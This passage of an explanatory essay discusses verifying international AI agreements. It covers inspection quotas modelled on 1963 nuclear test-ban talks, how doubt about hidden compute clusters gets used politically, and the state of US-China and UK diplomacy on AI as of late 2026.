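No combination of methods removes all doubt, so governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. Daley recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union faced the same choice in early 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Neither number came from scientific analysis, and each side was also weighing the risk that inspectors would spy. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required such inspections.

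In the example of 10,000 buildings, two independent tests leave about five buildings under suspicion on average. If inspectors pick among them at random, three visits will reach the hidden cluster about 60 percent of the time and seven about 88 percent. A quota of three visits would therefore leave about a 40 percent chance of missing the cluster. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what the cluster could do and how badly each side wants the agreement.

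Politicians can also exploit the doubt. Daley takes an example from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. A country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a full test ban stressed the easiest version of this trick, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and how much a cheat would risk. Physics supported both arguments. An opponent of an AI agreement could cite undersea clusters or networks of 16-chip sites in the same way.

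Daley worries most about a cycle in which governments that fear spying limit inspectors' access, the limits leave more doubt, and domestic opponents cite the doubt to demand more access. He suggests that experts from both sides test monitoring methods together before either government commits to a position. Seismologists did this for two decades before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but he thinks there will not be that much time for AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, likewise treats the required level of certainty as a political choice and discusses it in a separate chapter from the technical options.

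Even with clear rules for detection, governments would still have to decide how to respond. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, observes that radar can detect incoming missiles, whereas the evidence of a dangerous AI project would be the judgement of a panel of experts who often disagree. Plan A lets each country destroy the other's data centres but has no agreed procedure for deciding what is forbidden. A Plan A author replied that governments could work through such cases one at a time, and that even this would be better than the present situation.

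### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but neither has a right to inspect the other's clusters. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of a shared need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's more specific claim that the leaders had agreed that humans must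 always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks.

On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out a plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The independent checks come closest to verification, but Burnham has so far proposed principles, and a right to enter a suspected site would require a much more detailed agreement.

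Friedman recommends starting with narrow steps, such as hotlines, advance notice of large projects and limited visits to declared civilian clusters. The new incident channel resembles a hotline. Daley's test case is an agreement to declare training runs above a set size, which would warn each side of the other's progress without limiting that progress. Until Washington and Beijing accept at least a declaration agreement of this kind, neither is entitled to know about the other's clusters, and a secret cluster would break no promise.
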